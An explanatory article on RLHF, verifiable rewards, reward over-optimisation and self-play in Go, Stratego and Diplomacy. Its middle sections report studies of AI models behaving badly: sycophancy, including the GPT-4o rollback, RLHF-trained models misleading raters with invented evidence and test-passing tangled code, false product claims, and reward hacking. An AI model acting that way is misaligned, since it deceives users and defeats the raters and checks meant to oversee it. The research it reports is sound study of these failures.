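# Can self-play take language models beyond human preference, and what should they be trained toward instead?

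## What are preference training and self-play?

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce the outputs people say they prefer. Self-play trains a system on material it generates itself, such as games against its own copies or, for a language model, problems it sets and then tries to solve. Preference training turned the text predictors of around 2020 into the chatbots that followed. Self-play comes from game programs, and it made DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero better at Go than any human player. Researchers now apply it to language models, partly in the hope of escaping any limits that human judgement puts on models trained to please people. Both methods usually use reinforcement learning.

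### Policy and reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models after initial training on web text, introduces it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The designer supplies only this reward, and the thermostat has to learn the policy, which is the rule for choosing on or off at each temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Choices that bring reward then become more likely, and after many rounds the policy settles near "on when it is below 70, off otherwise".

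With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature and a whole written answer takes the place of the switch. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training draws an answer from the policy, scores it, and shifts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) by an amount of this form:

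change in parameters ∝ (how good the answer was) × (the direction that makes this answer more likely)

A positive score makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely. At this stage the policy learns what to aim for only through that score, so the source of the score matters a great deal. It is easy to write a formula that scores how well a thermostat works, but no one knows how to write one that scores an explanation of opportunity cost for a beginner.

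### RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the missing formula from people's choices. Researchers first tried the idea in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. The classic account for chatbots is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

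The team first trained GPT-3 to answer questions. A raw text predictor given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. So contractors wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. All later training starts from this model.

Next, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yielded many comparisons. As Lambert points out, it is also much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

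The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, an old model of paired contests which assumes that each item has a hidden strength:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 82% of the time. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the total of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice. The loss here is about 0.2 if the rater chose A and about 1.7 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the network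 is adjusted much more strongly to narrow the gap between the scores or reverse their order.

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82% as scores of 2.0 and 0.5, so a reward of 2.0 doesn't mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense, only that people would probably prefer it to one that scored 0.5. The scores also can't be more consistent than the people whose choices they're based on. In the InstructGPT project, two contractors agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with just under 70%.

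The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(answer) − β × log( P_policy(answer) / P_start(answer) )

The subtracted part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is usually called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the policy has come to produce an answer with reward 2.0 twenty times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the answer still nets 1.7. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the answer nets only 0.5, so the policy has far less to gain from favouring it. The penalty is needed because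 the reward model is only approximate and becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from the kind it was trained on, a problem called over-optimisation.

In this last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It worked very well by the project's own measure. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked the new models about as much.

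That standard is itself a preference, though. The paper describes the procedure as fitting GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and does not claim to capture human values more broadly. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they often had to guess what the customer wanted. A human-preference target is a goal of this kind, defined by which of several outputs people say they prefer.

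### When a program gives the reward

Lambert contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, where one can only ask readers which they prefer, with answering questions that have a clear right answer. For the second kind, developers can replace the reward model with a short program, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Given the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", the program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the program runs the code on a few inputs and checks the outputs. Lambert, who was in the group that coined the term, recalls that they nearly called it "RL with ground truth rewards". They changed the name because a coding task can have many correct solutions and no single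 answer key, but a test can still check each solution. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer by fixed rules, such as running code or checking a proof. Those rules can be incomplete. The Fibonacci example in the textbook has three tests, for n = 0, 1 and 10, and a function that only stored the answers 0, 1 and 55 would pass them all. Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure, and it can happen with a verifier as well as with a reward model. Still, correctness in mathematics and code is much harder to fake than charm, and many RLVR projects have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert adds in *Lecture 5* of a course based on the textbook that the penalty has begun to return for long tasks in which a model uses tools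 over many steps.

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that has the policy answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Because the group average serves as the baseline, GRPO does not need a second network to estimate the policy's expected reward.

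GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and all the weights are zero. The policy can therefore learn only from problems it solves some of the time, so many developers select problems in advance with a success rate between roughly 20% and 80%. As the policy improves, more of these problems become too easy to learn from, and a person or a program has to supply harder ones.

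### Self-play: proposer and solver

In self-play, a model trains on tasks, opponents or comparisons that it generates itself. A Go program needs only a copy of itself as an opponent. Language models have no built-in game, so most designs divide the work between a proposer, which sets tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The two are often the same model given different instructions.

In one round, the proposer might write a programming exercise and the solver might attempt it eight times. A verifier runs the programs, and GRPO trains the solver to favour the attempts that passed. The proposer can also earn a reward, for example a higher one when the solver passes on some attempts and fails on others, which encourages exercises at the edge of the solver's ability. In another family of methods, people supply the prompts instead of a proposer, and the policy generates competing answers that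 are compared to produce training data.

Self-play determines where the training material comes from, but not the reward. A model can invent its own tasks and still train against a reward model built from contractors' rankings. The target is then still people's preferences, however little human data the loop uses. Likewise, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't require self-play, since it can use a fixed set of human-written problems.

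Where no verifier exists, a judge has to score the answer. A judge is a person or model whose score is an opinion, with no guarantee of being right. The reward model in RLHF is one kind of judge, and an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers is another. Lambert reprints a well-known set of such instructions, which tell the model to ignore the order of the two answers and not to favour the longer one, biases that a proof checker doesn't have.

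Developers try to make a judge more consistent by giving it a rubric, a list of written criteria for scoring an answer. One example in the textbook is for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. It also calls for informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity. A few lines of code could come close to checking the count, but the language criterion is as much a matter of taste as the goldfish poems. The rubric breaks one large opinion into ten smaller ones, some of them nearly factual. It doesn't turn the judge into a verifier, and since a language model commonly writes the rubric as well as applying it, opinion affects both the criteria and the scores.

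The curator's request is an open-ended task, meaning it has many good answers and no rule that settles which is best. In the InstructGPT data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customer requests, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering. The clean contrast between RLHF and RLVR is a simplification for teaching, as Lambert tells students. In practice, developers now mix verifiers, reward models and rubrics to train a single model.

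### Three meanings of "beyond human preference"

People who hope that self-play will take language models "beyond human preference" can mean any of three things, which the later sections cover separately.

Going beyond human preference may mean that the model performs better than people do. AlphaGo Zero is the standard example, and its results were easy to judge because anyone who knows the rules of Go can score a finished game. Training towards human preference doesn't obviously rule out this kind of progress. If choosing the better poem is easier than writing one, contractors' choices could train a model to write a poem that none of them could have written.

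Going "beyond human preference" may mean that the model is right where people cannot judge. For example, a rater with an hour to compare two versions of a formal proof many thousands of lines long will probably favour the one that reads more smoothly, even if it contains a mistake. A proof checker accepts only a valid proof. The rater and the checker's designer both want a correct proof, but the rater has no means of telling which version is correct.

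Or they may mean that training aims at something other than what people prefer. The program that checks for 77 gives a clumsy correct answer the same reward as an elegant one, so RLVR on school arithmetic already does this, even though the model surpasses nobody at that level and any rater could have marked the work. Changing the target is a much larger step on open-ended tasks, such as writing a eulogy or giving advice, because they lack the built-in aim that a designer can copy into the reward for Go or arithmetic. Even if a model wrote all its own practice tasks, someone would still need to decide what counts as doing them well.

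## Does training on human preference set a ceiling?

### Karpathy's imagined AlphaGo

The best-known argument that training on human preference sets a ceiling comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in his August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*. The post contrasts RLHF with the training of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was rewarded for winning games of Go and eventually beat the best human players. Karpathy then imagines training the same program on human preference. Developers would show people pairs of board positions and ask which they preferred. They would collect perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy calls such a reward model a "vibe check" and thinks the program would not have achieved anything interesting.

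He gives two reasons. People's impressions can be wrong, since a position may look strong and still lose the game. Much worse, in his view, the program would soon find bad positions, unlike any in the 100,000 comparisons, that the reward model happens to score very highly. The same thing happens with language models. A policy may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates that text as excellent. Developers can add these answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but the policy then finds others, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. A program trained on wins doesn't have to stop for this reason, because only a win earns the reward.

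Karpathy wrote in the post that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. That began to change the next month, when OpenAI released o1. He also listed rewriting Java code in Python as a task without an objective reward, but a test suite now looks like a natural way to score it. His other examples, summarising an article and telling a joke, still need a judge. Karpathy has also become more sceptical of reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he doesn't seem to think that better reasoning models have solved the problem of finding an objective reward.

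### Why preference training has to stop early

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a policy comes to exploit its reward model. This required knowing the true quality of the answers throughout training, and human ratings would have cost too much. The researchers instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

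They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so that d measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

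best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gold reward is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

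Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores, but the KL penalty did not. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, and at any given distance the gold score was the same as without it, so it worked like stopping early. The team warns that the KL result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then quality still rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where length improves them.

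Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes the results of these algorithms, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

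More comparisons do help, but less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. They then repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly. If the square-root formula holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also supports Karpathy's remark about short runs, since K should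 grow only as fast as log M. In this setting preference data sets no fixed ceiling, though each further improvement costs far more than the last.

Developers can also collect new comparisons from raters during training. Gao and colleagues predict an extra gold reward of b × d × log k if developers divide a run into k rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons in each. They derived this prediction from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

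These experiments measure how far a policy can drift from the preferences used to label the data. They can't test whether those preferences were right, because they define the labelling model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Testing Karpathy's other worry, that human impressions mislead, requires questions with known answers.

### When approval and truth come apart

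Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

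The team then tested whether preference data encourages this. They wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the team had picked each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

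A slight leaning in the reward model can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and let the gap be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. With light training and a KL penalty of strength β,

change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × gap / β

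With a gap of 0.5 and β of 1, training raises the share of responses in which the model agrees from 20% to about 28%. If the gap is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in public reward models and found it positive for roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a false belief. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

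How strongly raters prefer agreeable answers depends a great deal on who they are and what developers ask them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate rather than flattering. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

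On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. By OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now says was wrong. The testers were also making a human judgement, but they had spent a long time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

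*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that preference training can produce models that mislead raters. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program, and student programmers had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them as the reward. They used reward models fitted to human judgements for the reading task, and for programming they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

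| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

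Correctness barely changed. In the second row, the raters did worse than chance, even though they were paid more for correct verdicts. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small and the raters were hurried, and more time might have narrowed the gap.

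In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in AI assistants trained with RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction in a simulated shop. When an assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% after. When it knew the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. By that measure, the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become confused about them.

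Raters' preferences may also be weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many justified the answer they had rejected. This suggests that raters often care little which answer they choose, though it doesn't prove that their original choices were bad, since the swap came afterward. Wu also trained reward models on data with half the labels reversed at random, which leaves nothing to learn. Using such a reward model to pick the best of several answers brought no real improvement, but its scores still rose as it had more answers to pick from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

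### A policy that is always wrong

A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose the questions are too hard for the raters, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if the rater approves it and 0 otherwise. Raters approve a plain correct answer 55% of the time and a polished wrong one 65% of the time. If the policy gives the correct answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.55q + 0.65(1 − q) = 0.65 − 0.10q

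If raters approve 55% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, the policy that maximises approval gives only wrong answers. A model that starts out 80% correct has an approval rate of 57%. Training can raise that to 65%, but only by making the model less accurate. More raters wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 55% and the 65% more precisely.

A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy but doesn't change the direction. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^(0.10/β). If 20% of answers are wrong at the start, that share rises to about 40% with β = 0.1 and about 97% with β = 0.02.

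The result changes if the policy can also write a polished correct answer that raters approve 70% of the time. The best policy is then always right, even though the raters know no more than before. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect when corrections with explanations did much better than corrections without them. So on questions that raters can't check, preference training leads to correct answers only if being right makes an answer easier to defend.

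### Judging is often easier than doing

A model can still outperform the people who rate it. Karpathy himself considers RLHF a useful step, mainly because a rater who would struggle to write a good poem can still pick one from a handful. If the quality of a model's poems follows a bell curve, the best of 16 will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. Training can make poems that good typical, and the raters can then choose among 16 better poems. The poems can keep improving well past anything the raters could write, as long as they keep varying in quality and the raters can still tell which is best.

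The raters don't even have to be very reliable. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues added random noise to the labels, so that about a third of them contradicted the gold model's preference. The gold reward still grew with the number of comparisons, along nearly the same curve. Random errors largely cancel out, but the errors of Wen and colleagues' raters didn't, because they consistently favoured a kind of answer that the policy could learn to write.

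In Karpathy's imagined AlphaGo, people compare positions in the middle of a game, which takes nearly as much skill as playing. If developers instead showed them finished games and asked who had won, anyone who knew the rules could answer. The program might still exploit flaws in the reward model, and developers would need new comparisons to correct them. But the raters' weakness at Go would no longer hold it back, so it could become far stronger than any of them while training only on human answers.

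The limit therefore depends on what raters can judge, rather than what they can do themselves, and it shifts with the conditions under which they judge. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people also produced the answer key that revealed the raters' mistakes. Three to five people worked on each question, and they read the same passages with no time limit.

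## Why did self-play surpass people at board games?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games or opinions, unlike Karpathy's imagined AlphaGo, which learns from people's opinions of board positions. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, played millions of games against itself and learned from who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) explains the method.

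### The training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a position and returns a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

The program doesn't simply play the network's favourite move. It looks ahead first, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which explored 1,600 possible continuations before each move in training. At every step of a continuation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

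Q + k × p × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

where k is a constant and Q is the average of the network's win estimates for the positions that the search has already reached through that move. At first, the second term dominates and the search mostly follows the network's suggestions. That term shrinks as a move collects visits, so Q gradually takes over. A move that looked promising but leads to bad positions stops attracting visits, and a move that the network underrated can overtake it.

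When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, π. (Later in a game, the program plays the most visited move.) Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visited them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The new probabilities are 25%, 70% and 5%, so the second move replaces the first as the most likely. Silver and colleagues report that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone.

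The program plays both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules then determine the winner. Every position from the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p + c × ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the win estimate. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player lost, this is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term, summed over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example it is about 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network had given the search's probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. The last term has a very small weight and discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent overfitting.

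Looking ahead finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, and the network then learns to suggest those moves immediately, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The game result is just as important, because the search relies on the network's win estimates, and only real wins and losses can correct those estimates. The result is a grounded reward, meaning one fixed by something outside the model, in this case the rules of Go.

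The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games, taking roughly 0.4 seconds per move. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could replace it in generating training games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

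A larger version trained for 40 days and reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, its network reached only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. So even after 29 million games, much of the program's strength came from looking ahead.

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. Within 24 hours of training, it beat leading programs in all three games. In Go, it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

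### Predicting experts and beating them

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of strong human players in games from an online Go server. The loss was nearly the same, but it used the human's move in place of the search's probabilities and put much less weight on the win estimate. This network chose the human move in 60.4% of test positions, more than any previously published program. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting both experts' moves and the winners of professional games. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

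This is the clearest case of a human target limiting a system, because the two networks had the same design and differed mainly in what they learned from. A network that predicted experts perfectly would also repeat their mistakes, and training would penalise it for finding a better move. AlphaGo Zero found such moves. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most was one that professionals often play, but it later came to favour a previously unknown variation, which training to predict experts would have discouraged.

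The human-trained network learned to imitate moves, though, not to satisfy people's preferences. Imitation is a stricter limit than preference because, as the previous section argued, people who can recognise a better result can help train a program that plays better than they do.

The comparison also doesn't show that human data is harmful as a starting point. AlphaGo Master used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games before training to win, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

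### Why a two-player game has a clear goal

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

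Rock-paper-scissors is a small example, with a win scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent can exploit this by always playing paper. The opponent then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 points per round on average. Someone who plays each option a third of the time can't be exploited this way, because a win, a loss and a draw are equally likely whatever the opponent picks, so the average score is zero.

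Self-play can find such a strategy because each copy of a program is rewarded for exploiting the other's weaknesses, which pushes the other to remove them. It can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if one copy favours rock, the other learns paper, the first switches to scissors, and the other then switches to rock. Some algorithms avoid this, for example by averaging a player's strategies over all of training. Averaged over a full cycle, rock, paper and scissors are each played a third of the time.

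The rules of a two-player zero-sum game determine its equilibria, so nobody has to decide what good play means. Two programs may reach different equilibria, but each program's strategy is still safe against every opponent. Some alignment methods borrow this idea and look for an equilibrium in a game scored by human preferences.

The guarantee does not extend to winning. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each wins nothing, on average, even against someone who always plays rock. In a game like Go, a program that plays well is likely to beat people mainly because they make mistakes that lose them the game.

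Stratego is a much harder test than rock-paper-scissors. Each player has 40 pieces, whose ranks are hidden from the opponent until they meet in battle, and tries to capture the other side's flag. Bluffing matters, but a bluff is worth less the more the opponent expects it (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Expensive earlier attempts had failed to match the best human players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that reached what the paper calls a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars.

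Their program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The program won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the match. Niemeijer knew that its strategy stayed the same throughout, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next, but he evidently didn't find one he could rely on.

The Stratego program Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). It trained for a week on 16 graphics processors, and a second network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, trained for four days on four more. The total cost was a few thousand dollars, or tens of thousands of games per dollar. The program made large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller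 ones later, partly to avoid cycling through the same strategies.

### When players have to cooperate

In Diplomacy, only one player can win outright, but winning almost always requires temporary allies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes down orders at the same time, and one player's units can support another's attack. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from their moves.

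Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. DORA still scored an average of 78% against them over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck.

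They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it by putting one copy of a program among six copies of another. A score of about 14.3%, or one seventh, would mean that the single copy did as well as each of the others. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
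| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot and DORA each did badly when playing among six copies of the other. Weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's result, because SearchBot should then have done well against six copies of it. Even two versions of DORA, trained by the same method with different random numbers, were incompatible.

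This is probably because the seven-player game has many equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria work badly together. Similarly, driving on the left and driving on the right both work well, as long as everyone makes the same choice. In Diplomacy, an order to support an attack has to match the attack exactly, so the support fails if two allies expect different plans. Self-play can settle on any workable set of habits, and nothing in the rules favors the ones that people use.

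Games with more than two players don't always have this problem. Self-play has beaten top professionals at six-player poker, which offers little scope for alliances. But in games that depend on cooperation, a self-taught program may not play well with people even if it has unlimited computing power, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

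Their solution was to keep self-play close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate human players, and its move probabilities, written τ, served as an anchor. In the self-play that followed, each simulated player tried to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(policy, τ)

This has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF. For a fixed set of expected scores, the best policy multiplies the human probability of each move by e^(expected score / λ). Suppose people choose a customary move 50% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time, and the unusual move has an expected score 0.02 higher. The policy still chooses the customary move about 41 times as often when λ is 0.1, but almost always chooses the unusual one when λ is 0.001.

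The new program, Diplodocus, drew λ at random from a set of values when it predicted players' moves, to allow for differences in how closely they followed human habits. It used a low λ for its own moves, so it could take advantage of what people were likely to do without copying them.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Among players with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd out of 43. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly played at an expert level. Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most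 like to cooperate with.

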